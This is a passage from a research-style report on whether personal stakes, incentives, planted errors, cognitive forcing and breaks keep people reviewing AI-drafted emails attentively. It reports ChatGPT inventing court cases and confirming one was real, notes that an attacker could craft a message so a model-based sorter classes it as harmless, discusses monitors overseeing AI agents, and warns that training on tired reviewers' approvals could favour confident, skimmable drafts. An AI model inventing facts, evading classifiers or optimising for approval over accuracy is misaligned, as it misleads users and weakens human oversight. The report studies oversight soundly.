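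The pilots' feelings of accountability predicted their checking, but this doesn't show that the feelings caused it. The researchers assigned only the accountability instructions, which had no clear effect. They compared the pilots by reported feeling only after seeing that result, and pilots who feel accountable may differ from their colleagues in many other ways.

Suppose that 50 of 100 pilots are conscientious and check the automation 80% of the time, while the other 50 check it 40% of the time, whether or not they feel accountable. Suppose also that 40 of the conscientious pilots and 10 of the others say they feel accountable. The pilots who feel accountable will then check 72% of the time on average, and those who don't will check 48% of the time. Feeling accountable would predict this 24-point difference only because conscientious pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

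The influence could also run the other way, from performance to a sense of responsibility. A pilot who has just checked everything and flown well may feel happier to take responsibility for the flight than one who has made several mistakes.

The failure of the imposed accountability is also hard to interpret. Professional pilots already answer to airlines and regulators for their decisions, so an experimenter's instructions may have added little to the accountability they felt. If so, the result is better evidence about the effect of adding stakes than about the effect of already having them. A workshop owner who already worries about losing customers might also respond little to another reminder.

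When the same pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" cues that they had expected to see but that had not been there. Interviews may therefore be a poor test of whether someone checked. An employee might sincerely recall checking a price against a quote they never opened.

### Whether rewards stop attention from falling

The airmen who missed submarines on long patrols had about as strong a motive to stay attentive as anyone could, but their detection rate still fell. Their motivation may still have helped, since less motivated observers might have done worse.

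In 2016, Michael Esterman and colleagues tested whether money could prevent the decline. Participants did a demanding ten-minute attention task in which they had to respond to most images but hold back when a target appeared. They started with $18 and, in one version, lost a small amount for every error. In the other, they would lose all $18 if they responded wrongly to one particular target near the end.

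Performance declined as usual when people faced small, continuous losses. The prospect of one large loss reduced the decline, especially among people who did that version second. The group's earlier work found that continuous rewards and penalties improved performance overall without reducing the decline. Money can therefore raise attention without preventing it from falling, although the prospect of a large loss seems to help people sustain it.

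An owner reviewing email drafts faces many small risks and an occasional large one. An owner who knows that this afternoon's queue contains a $5,000 contract may stay alert until they reach it. But if the dangerous draft looks like any other, the owner has no warning to expect it. The experiment also lasted only ten minutes, so it is only loosely comparable to email review.

### Paying people to resist wrong advice from an AI

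Recent experiments have tested whether money makes people less willing to accept an AI's mistakes. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six difficult questions about small visual details in films. They chose questions that their AI system almost always answered wrongly, and participants could decline to answer any of them.

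In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Saying "I don't know" cost nothing. In the second and third experiments, the researchers reminded these participants of the money before every question. The table shows how the results changed when money was at stake.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right answers with AI |
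|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice on request (812 people) | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| On request, with reminders (843 people) | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| Shown automatically, with reminders (853 people) | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

Financial incentives made people with access to AI advice more accurate in all three experiments. In the two experiments where they had to request the advice, they also requested it less often, on 4.9 questions out of six instead of 5.4 in one and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the other. So people relied on the AI less when they had money at stake.

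But paid participants with AI remained far too willing to answer. In the first of these experiments, they got about 17% of the questions right and 81% wrong, losing about 6 cents per question. They would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time. Unpaid participants without AI got 28% right, so the money fell well short of offsetting the bad advice. The AI also made paid participants much more confident. Their confidence averaged 73.5 with the AI and 37.7 without it.

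The experiment with automatic advice is the closest to approve-before-send review, because the AI's answer appeared whether or not participants wanted it. But the sums were tiny, and participants who doubted an answer about a film costume had nothing like last month's quote to check it against. The results show that a small financial loss is not enough to make people reject a confident wrong answer. They are much weaker evidence of what a $5,000 loss would do when the reviewer has the facts available.

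In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave participants reasoning puzzles, which people can solve by thinking harder. Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows the share of puzzles participants solved.

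| Puzzle | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| AI right when consulted | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI wrong when consulted | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback raised accuracy by about 15 points on puzzles where the AI was wrong and by about 22 points on puzzles people did without AI. Compared with having no AI, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 points without the incentive and 19 points with it. This comparison is rough, because each person did only one puzzle without AI. Still, the incentive seems to have made people better at puzzles in general without making them any less vulnerable to bad advice.

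The improvement was larger among people who consulted the AI when it was wrong. They followed its wrong answer 73% of the time across all three experiments, but 58% of the time with payment and feedback. Shaw and Nave always gave payment and feedback together, so either could be responsible. The workshop owner has money at stake but gets little feedback, and may not see the same benefit.

### Why higher stakes can't justify checking everything

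Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show mathematically how stakes should affect reliance on AI. Write *a* for the chance that the AI is right, *h* for the chance that the person would be right after working out their own answer, *k* for the cost of that effort and *S* for how much better a right answer is than a wrong one. A person who wants the best result on average should accept the AI's answer whenever

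*a* ≥ *h* − *k*/*S*.

If the effort costs $1 and a right reply is worth $20 more than a wrong one, the owner should accept the agent's answer even if it is up to 5 percentage points less likely to be right than their own. If a mistake costs $1,000, that margin shrinks to 0.1 points, but it stays above zero as long as the effort has any cost.

This supports part of the personal-stakes argument, since people with more to lose should check more. But like the rule for when a draft is worth reading, the formula requires knowing the stakes of the particular message. The owner can worry about the workshop's reputation without knowing which of forty replies could damage it.

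Holstein and colleagues then tested whether paying people for independent work reduces their reliance on AI. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus if they had chosen to solve the picture themselves. A third also earned 3 pence, but their bonus for solving a picture themselves was 6 pence and applied only when the AI's confidence was low.

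People in the first group accepted the AI's answer without trying the picture themselves 50.5% of the time. The share was 13.0% with the bonus on every picture and 19.9% with the targeted bonus. Accuracy was similar in the three groups, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%. Holstein and colleagues report these differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but the differences are so small compared with the variation between people that an ordinary comparison of 60 people with 60 others couldn't distinguish them from chance.

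The large fall in reliance was partly an illusion. With a bonus on every picture, people often chose to "solve" a picture and then gave the AI's answer anyway, at a rate of 45.4% compared with 17.3% without a bonus. Some will have agreed with the AI after a proper look, but others said they did it for the money. In an office that rewards visible checking, employees could likewise open the old quote because the log records it and then approve the draft without comparing the numbers.

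### Lawyers who signed invented citations

Lawyers have a lot to lose from a false statement in court. In American federal courts, a lawyer's signature on a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. Judges can fine them, clients can leave, and the opposing side has a strong incentive to look for mistakes.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline in New York, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and it supplied court decisions that did not exist. In March 2023, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed a document citing them. LoDuca had read it for style and flow but had not looked up the decisions. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find them, the judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and the two lawyers submitted more text that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023, the judge fined them and their firm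 $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the false decisions.

The document carried LoDuca's name, and he checked what he could judge from the page alone, as many email reviewers might. He was relying on Schwartz, a colleague of many years, and didn't know the research came from ChatGPT. Schwartz did know, and even asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, but the reply was yes. He later said he had not realised it could make cases up. Fear of a fine can't make someone look for an error they don't believe is possible, and in early 2023 fewer people knew that ChatGPT could invent cases.

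Cases have continued even though later lawyers had plenty of warning. The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material in legal filings. By November 2025, it listed more than 500 cases from around the world. Many involve people who were representing themselves, so the number involving lawyers is smaller.

The cases that do involve lawyers show that people with personal stakes can still make this kind of error, but not how often lawyers fail to check. 500 bad documents would be 0.05% of the total if lawyers had filed a million AI-assisted documents over the same period, and 5% if they had filed 10,000. Nobody has counted how often lawyers found an invented case and deleted it before filing, because judges never see those cases. The database also misses inventions that neither the court nor the other side noticed.

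The count also doesn't show whether the threat of sanctions helps. Lawyers might have filed ten times as many false citations without that threat. To find out, a researcher would need to compare lawyers who face different penalties but use similar tools for similar work, and know how many false citations the tools gave each group.

Personal stakes are also more likely to keep reviewers attentive when the document is a court filing, because an invented case is easy to expose. Anyone with access to a legal database can search for it, and the opposing side is likely to do so. A customer who receives a wrong delivery date has no opposing lawyer to check it.

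### When the reviewer doesn't feel the loss

A personal stake can affect checking only if the reviewer expects the loss. Suppose that 3% of the agent's drafts are faulty, each fault that goes out costs the workshop $200 in lost business, and a check costs $1 and catches 70% of faults. Checking then prevents an average loss of $4.20 per draft, well above its cost. But if only one customer in five complains and the rest quietly go elsewhere, the owner sees only a fifth of the losses. Judging by experience, they will think that a $1 check prevents only 84 cents of loss per draft and conclude that it isn't worth doing, even though it saves them money.

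Long delays could have a similar effect. If a customer discovers a wrong measurement when the table arrives three months later, the owner may blame the order form or the carpenter instead of the email they approved. The owner would then learn little about reviewing drafts, even from a costly mistake.

The person who suffers from the mistake may also be out of sight. Cummings argues that computer interfaces can act as a "moral buffer", distance that makes people feel less responsible for what they do. Cummings cites Milgram's experiments, in which an authority figure told people to give electric shocks to someone who was secretly acting. About 70% refused when they could see the other person, compared with 35% when they couldn't. Refusing an order to hurt someone is very different from checking a price in a draft, so this is weak evidence about email. But an owner who knows the customer by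 sight has an advantage over a company's support staff, who may approve replies to thousands of strangers.

Sharing the work can also weaken stakes. In a study of 144 students, Skitka compared people who flew the simulator alone with two-person crews in which both members were responsible for monitoring it. A second person should have doubled the chances of noticing a problem, but the crews made no fewer omission or commission errors than people working alone. This may be partly because Skitka gave the co-pilots multiplication problems to do at the same time. Each person may also have left some of the checking to the other.

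*Check the box!*, a study of automated aids in hiring, explains that this diffusion of responsibility can also occur when people share a task with an automated system. An office worker who approves a draft may think the agent has already checked the facts and a colleague will notice anything serious. The manager may believe the worker has read the draft.

A sole owner has only the agent to leave the checking to. The argument from personal stakes is therefore strongest for people who write to a few customers they know, when a mistake could cost them a lot and they would soon find out about it. It is much weaker for an employee who answers routine questions from a shared inbox, even if the employee's name is at the bottom of every message.

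Stakes probably raise the effort people put into messages they recognise as important. The experiments with payments support this, as do the interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, though people's accounts of their own diligence may be unreliable. One interviewee admitted that, when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." No experiment has shown that stakes keep reviewers catching errors at a steady rate over hundreds of drafts. The short experiments give some reason to doubt it, because small losses did not change the usual decline in attention, and people who were paid were still susceptible to wrong advice.

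Reputation is the least tested of the four stakes, although it is probably the one that people who trust approve-before-send review rely on most. It might draw attention to the wrong part of a message. An owner who wants to seem friendly and competent can improve a greeting in five seconds and see the benefit at once, while checking the price usually confirms that it was right.

### An experiment on real mail

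A good test would spend about 12 weeks following people who review AI-drafted replies in their own jobs. The researcher would randomly assign each reviewer's replies to go out under either the reviewer's name or the organisation's. Some reviewers would also lose part of a bonus for each fault they missed, and some would have to explain a random sample of their approvals to a well-informed colleague every week. Randomising the three conditions independently would show the effect of each. The test could not include legal liability, because researchers cannot assign it to people.

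Each reviewer would also receive messages with planted errors, such as a changed price or a missing warning, which the system would intercept before they reached a customer. The researcher would record how often reviewers caught the errors and how often they rejected messages needlessly.

To separate the effect of stakes from the effect of knowledge, half of the planted errors should concern facts shown next to the draft, and half should concern facts the reviewer must remember or look up. If stakes help only when the source is on the screen, caring about the customer doesn't make up for not having the source. The researcher should also give some reviewers no feedback about the planted errors until the end, because weekly feedback would tell them about mistakes that customers seldom report.

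The most important result is the change over time. Suppose 100 people with a given stake and 100 without it each see one planted error a week. Comparing the first three weeks with the last three would give 300 planted errors per group in each period. That is enough to detect, with reasonable reliability, a difference of about 16 percentage points between the two groups' declines. Detecting a smaller difference would require more people or more planted errors, but too many planted errors would make everyone more alert.

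The personal-stakes claim would be right if reviewers with something to lose started at 80% and were still there in the twelfth week, while the others fell from 60% to 40%. If the reviewers with something to lose fell from 80% to 60%, stakes would have made them better reviewers but not prevented decay.

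## Which changes keep reviewers checking

An employer can rarely give a reviewer a personal stake in every message, but it can change how many drafts the reviewer gets, what appears beside each draft and what must happen before it is sent. Most of the evidence on such changes comes from airports and laboratories. With some changes, reviewers catch more faults only because they object to more drafts overall, including ones that were fine.

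### Planted threats in airport scans

Airports have planted errors in real work for more than twenty years. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to a remark Broadbent made in 1964 about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was an added picture. If it was, the picture disappears and the screener examines the bag again, since it could also contain a real threat. If it wasn't, staff search the bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for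 Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that a screener who doesn't react to an added picture in time sees a message saying they missed it.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses the system partly to keep officers "focused and attentive" and partly to evaluate them, according to its *Threat Image Projection*. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

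Planted threats are a fairly good measure of how well airport screeners detect real ones. Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Auditors there tried to smuggle real prohibited items through, and screeners found 79% of them. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a smuggled item. But screeners overall caught a larger share of the planted threats than of the smuggled items, so a 90% score on planted threats doesn't mean that someone would stop 90% of real bombs.

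It is less clear whether planting threats makes people better at finding them. Screeners caught a growing share of the planted threats over the four years, but they may have learned to recognise the stored pictures, and the study had no comparison group working without planted threats.

Laboratory experiments do have comparison groups. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and only one worked. In that method, as Chen and Howe describe it in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), people judged 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which held a threat. Among these bags, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 in which half held a threat and people learned whether each answer was right. People then missed no larger a share of threats when threats were rare than during the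 bursts. But they raised more false alarms, and other experiments suggest that the benefit of a burst fades within a few dozen items.

The type of planted target mattered too. When people were looking for any kind of tool, frequently seeing one tool helped them find a rarer one. But a water bottle in 44% of the bags did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. An email program that plants spelling mistakes may therefore not help reviewers catch wrong prices.

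Chen and Howe compared planted targets with a second reader. Either two people searched every image, or one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target. The extra images raised the share with targets from 4% to 44%. With planted targets, people found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, without clear evidence that they got better at telling images with targets from those without. They also took 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5 to decide that an image held no target. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. With only 14 searchers per experiment, they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

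### How a mail program could plant an error

Suppose the agent drafts a message that correctly quotes $1,240 to a customer of the furniture workshop. The program copies the draft, changes the price to $1,420, removes the recipient's address so that the copy cannot be sent, and puts the copy in the owner's queue. If the owner corrects the price, the program displays a notice that this was a test. If the owner clicks "Send", nothing is sent, and the program points out the wrong price. In both cases, it then shows the original draft for approval. The customer receives only the original, perhaps a minute late.

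The planted faults should resemble the agent's real ones, including omissions, which the program can create by deleting a sentence. They should also be hard to recognise as tests. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports that about one planted threat in six looks artificial, for example because a bomb lies at a different angle from everything else in the tray. The paper estimates that without the badly aligned images, the miss rate at the airport studied would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. A changed digit in the agent's own draft is even harder to recognise as a test. But if every test involves a price, the owner will learn to check only prices.

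The program's designer also has to choose what feedback to give the owner. Caruso and colleagues found that people who received feedback after every item became considerably more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. Most of that feedback confirms that no target was there. It is reasonable to guess that an email program would avoid this by giving feedback only on its planted errors, because all of the feedback would then remind the owner that drafts can be wrong.

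Planting errors takes time, and it shows people false prices that they may later repeat on the phone, so the correction has to appear at once. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it planted nothing. Similarly, an owner who questions a price and learns that it was not a test might assume the price is right.

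Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error should get a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, that a manager could turn it into a performance score, and that people may then work to improve the score instead of the review.

### How many planted errors it takes to see a decline

An owner who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has an observed catch rate of 80%, but luck has a large effect on so few items. If *h* is the share caught, *n* is the number planted and *w* is 1.96, a standard formula gives the 95% interval for the true catch rate as

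[*h* + *w*²/2*n* ± *w*√(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n* + *w*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *w*²/*n*).

For 16 of 20, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%. For 80 of 100, it narrows to between 71% and 87%.

A decline in the catch rate is harder to establish than the rate itself, because it compares two uncertain measurements. If the owner catches 16 of 20 planted errors in spring and 12 of 20 in autumn, the drop could be chance, since a gap that large in either direction would turn up about 30% of the time with no real change. The owner would need about 81 planted errors in each period to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true fall from 80% to 60%.

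If one in 50 drafts contains a planted error, someone who reviews 20 drafts a day sees two planted errors a week. Collecting the 81 needed for the first measurement would take about 40 weeks, and averaging over that period would hide any early decline. Planting more errors would speed this up, but if a quarter of the queue were tests, the results would no longer show how the reviewer handles ordinary mail.

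A company with 50 such reviewers would collect 81 results in about four working days. It could then tell whether reviewing was getting worse across the office, but not which reviewers needed help. At the airport, Buser and colleagues calculated how many planted threats each screener had to see before the scores reliably separated good screeners from poor ones. Rough comparisons required about 125 threats per screener on average, and decisions with consequences for the individual required at least 214. In the final half-year, more than half of the screeners had not seen enough even for a rough comparison.

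Planted errors are more useful to a light user as reminders than as measurements. Missing one wrong price is little evidence that the owner's checking has declined, but it shows the owner a kind of mistake that customers may never report.

### Sending fewer drafts to a person

Another remedy is to ask for approval less often. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that requiring a person to approve every action leads to rubber-stamping. It recommends letting agents read information without approval, having one person approve low-risk changes, and requiring stricter approval for payments, deletions and external communications.

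This helps an agent that does many kinds of work, but if an agent only answers customers, all its messages would fall in the strictest group. The program would have to sort the messages themselves. AWS advises against using a language model for this if it reads the same untrusted content, because an attacker could write a message that the model classes as harmless. Fixed rules are safer, such as sending a draft to the owner whenever it contains a price, a date, a refund or a new recipient.

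Some products now run an automated check first and involve a person only when it finds a possible problem. The reviewer then has more time for each draft, and faults are more common in the queue, which should counteract the prevalence effect. But the reviewer can't catch faults in drafts that the check passes. The table shows the results for 1,000 drafts, 30 of them faulty, assuming that people catch 50% of faults when they review every draft and 80% when they review 200.

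| Arrangement | Faulty drafts the reviewer sees | Faulty drafts caught | Faulty drafts sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of all 1,000 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Review of 200, good sorting | 24 | 19 | 11 |
| Review of 200, poor sorting | 15 | 12 | 18 |

With these catch rates, the sorting must send at least 62.5% of the faulty drafts to the reviewer to be worthwhile. The reviewer can't tell whether it does, because they catch 80% of the faults they see either way. Spot checks of the unreviewed drafts are of limited help. With good sorting, 6 faulty drafts remain among the 800 that nobody reads. A random sample of 40 would contain none of them almost three times in four, and the owner would have to read more than 300 to be 95% sure of finding one.

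A system's ability to identify its own doubtful work can matter more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. An automated checker may also share the agent's weaknesses, so that if both read the wrong quote, the checker will accept the agent's wrong price.

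*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) is about AI companies that use automated monitors to oversee their own agents. It proposes planting flaws across everything the agents do and counting those that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. This would expose faults that a test of the reviewer's queue does not catch. According to *Handoff*, no such test of the human reviewers behind these monitors has been made public.

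### Making people think before they approve

A program can require reviewers to do some work on each draft instead of shortening the queue. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think*, using AI advice about replacing ingredients in meals. One design made people choose an ingredient before they saw the AI's suggestion, another showed the suggestion only to people who asked for it, and a third made everybody wait for it. They compared these "cognitive forcing" designs with ones that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

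In *To Trust or to Think*, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had to do something first, though they still accepted some. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought. The maker of an email agent who adopts such a design therefore has reason to expect fewer errors and more complaints. A company that judges its product by user satisfaction could easily remove the feature that made people check.

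Later experiments support having reviewers answer before they see the AI's recommendation, with some qualifications. In Swaroop's time-pressure study, hurried people followed fewer bad recommendations when they answered first, but they spent longer on each case. Paying for independent work is less reliable, since many of Holstein's participants collected the bonus and then gave the AI's answer anyway.

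*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people decide whether to engage with an AI's explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. If so, a compulsory review step will work best when it takes little effort and directly shows reviewers what is wrong with the draft. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers ran many checks that could not have revealed the defect, and making reviewers tick a box labelled "I have checked this draft" would probably lead to the same kind of ineffective checking.

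An owner who had to write every reply before seeing the agent's would have no use for the agent, but a program could hide just the draft's price and have the owner type the figure from the quote. If the owner enters $1,240 and the draft contains $1,420, the program can report the mismatch even if the owner is barely paying attention. This would take perhaps 15 seconds and work only for facts that the program can pick out. Nobody has tested it on email.

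The required effort also has to come when reviewers approve a draft. Beck's participants let more errors through when they had to enter the right value for each figure they rejected. Many approval screens also make rejecting more work than approving.

### Showing the source and marking doubtful claims

Showing the old quote beside the draft lets the owner compare the two numbers without opening anything. In the earlier example, a $1 check was worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $71. If the display cuts the cost of checking to 25 cents, that threshold falls to about $18, and many more drafts are worth checking.

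The experiment by Irons and colleagues suggests showing reviewers the relevant passage instead of the whole document. The passages saved time without reducing the share of errors people caught, but people rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the passages sometimes left out the supporting sentence. The program can also select the wrong source. If the agent took its price from a quote that the owner later replaced, showing that quote would make the outdated price look well supported.

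Displaying sources does little to help reviewers notice missing content, because there is no claim to attach a source to. Keeping the customer's message on the screen should help them spot unanswered questions, but it would not reveal the chemotherapy that a patient forgot to mention. AWS recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data and the possible consequences, with the main points highlighted. The reasoning is the riskiest of these, because explanations made Irons's participants much more likely to accept wrong answers.

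Highlighting doubtful claims directs attention within a draft, so it works only if the right claims are marked. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 30 programmers who used AI-written code. Marking the words to which the model had given the lowest probability brought no benefit. Programmers worked faster and made better-targeted edits when the marks showed words that a separate model predicted they would change. A language model may give a wrong price a very high probability, leaving it unmarked, and the owner might then read the highlighted delivery date and skip the price. Skitka's students similarly missed events that their aid did not report.

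### Second reviewers and training

A second reviewer tends to miss the same faults as the first. If each caught 60% of faults independently, together they would catch 84%. But Chen and Howe note that in Wolfe's experiments, a pair of searchers missed about as many rare targets as the better searcher would have alone. Skitka likewise found no benefit from a second crew member in the flight simulator.

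A second reviewer is more likely to help if they know something the first doesn't. The workshop's bookkeeper might notice a wrong price when the owner has forgotten the right one, while a second person who also can't see the quote adds only another click. Even a useful second reviewer roughly doubles the work of checking, so adding one makes sense mainly for messages where a mistake would be expensive.

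Skitka's experiment also compared three kinds of instruction. Some crews learned that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned how people come to rely too much on such aids. The table shows how many of the six wrong directives crews in each group followed on average.

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed |
|---|---|
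| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, plus training about the errors | 2.59 |

Only the third group did reliably better. Skitka concludes that the instruction to verify had no effect, but with roughly 30 crews in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every directive, which made no detectable difference. A standing reminder to check the draft before sending is similar, and people are likely to stop noticing it. Nothing Skitka tried reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

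People may check an automated aid more after seeing it fail than after only hearing that it can. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, half of them saw the aid make mistakes, while the rest were only told that it might. The researchers recorded how much of the necessary information people opened to verify each diagnosis, so they could measure checking even when nobody made an error. Those who had seen failures checked more, but still not everything they should have. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who checked least.

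For a new user of an email agent, this training could be a half-hour session with ten old drafts, three of them with serious faults, and an explanation of each fault the user misses. We don't know how long the benefit would last. Seeing the agent get something wrong may make people careful only briefly, as it seemed to with the programmers in Dissanayake's study, so a short refresher every month would probably work better than one long session.

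### Breaks and rotation

Screeners at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rotated among the X-ray screen and other checkpoint jobs about every 20 minutes. Laboratory evidence gives some support for this rotation. A half-hour break fully restored performance on Mackworth's clock test, and Vance's students refused risky apps more often after a day or more away from the permission screens.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts and rotation, and point out that these keep working when the reviewer's judgement has deteriorated. This is an advantage over training people to notice their own fatigue, since a reviewer who has stopped paying attention may not realise it. A program could show a reviewer 15 drafts and hold the rest until later. Customers would wait longer, though, and a reviewer who returns to a longer queue may hurry through it.

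A break can't help an owner catch a wrong price if they never knew the right one. Rotating between reviewing and writing might help. An owner who answers one customer in ten without the agent has to look up prices and decide what to ask, which could maintain both the knowledge and the habit. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular practice of this kind to prevent skill loss, but no experiment has measured its effect on catching faulty drafts.

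### What remains untested

No published study has tested any of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals on the approval of email drafts. Several have support from other work, but two are new in their paper and untested in any setting.

| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Record your own view before seeing the agent's | Reduced overreliance on AI advice |
| Plant known errors | Measures screeners fairly well; less clear as a way to improve them |
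| Take breaks and rotate tasks | Restored attention in the laboratory; untested on drafts |
| Answer a question such as what would change your mind | Untested on drafts |
| Review related actions as one batch | Untested on drafts |
| Keep the reviewer separate from anyone who gains from approval | Untested on drafts |
| Track whether reviewers seek more information when stakes rise | New and untested |
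| Track whether the agent's style changes as reviewers tire | New and untested |

Batching could help or hurt checking. Three messages to the same customer are easier to check together, because the owner can see if two of them give different delivery dates. But approving 50 unrelated replies with one button would be more like the way Cigna's doctors signed denials.

Reviewers can have a personal stake in the outcome and still be separate from those who gain by approval, because a person can have a stake in accuracy without having one in speed. For example, a colleague who handles the complaints has a reason to stop an optimistic promise that a salesperson on commission has a reason to let through.

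A mail program could easily track whether owners look up information before approving a message. For example, it can record whether the owner opens the old quote more often for a $5,000 order than for a $50 one. An owner who never opens it is probably not checking prices. But as with bonuses for visible checking, people could open the quote only to have it recorded.

The proposal to track the agent's style addresses a problem that the other remedies don't. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later versions on it. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed drafts, training could favour those qualities over accuracy and make the next version harder to review. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a risk but don't show that it has happened. They propose comparing approvals with an independent measure of how well people review before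 training on those approvals. This again requires someone to know which of the approved drafts were wrong.
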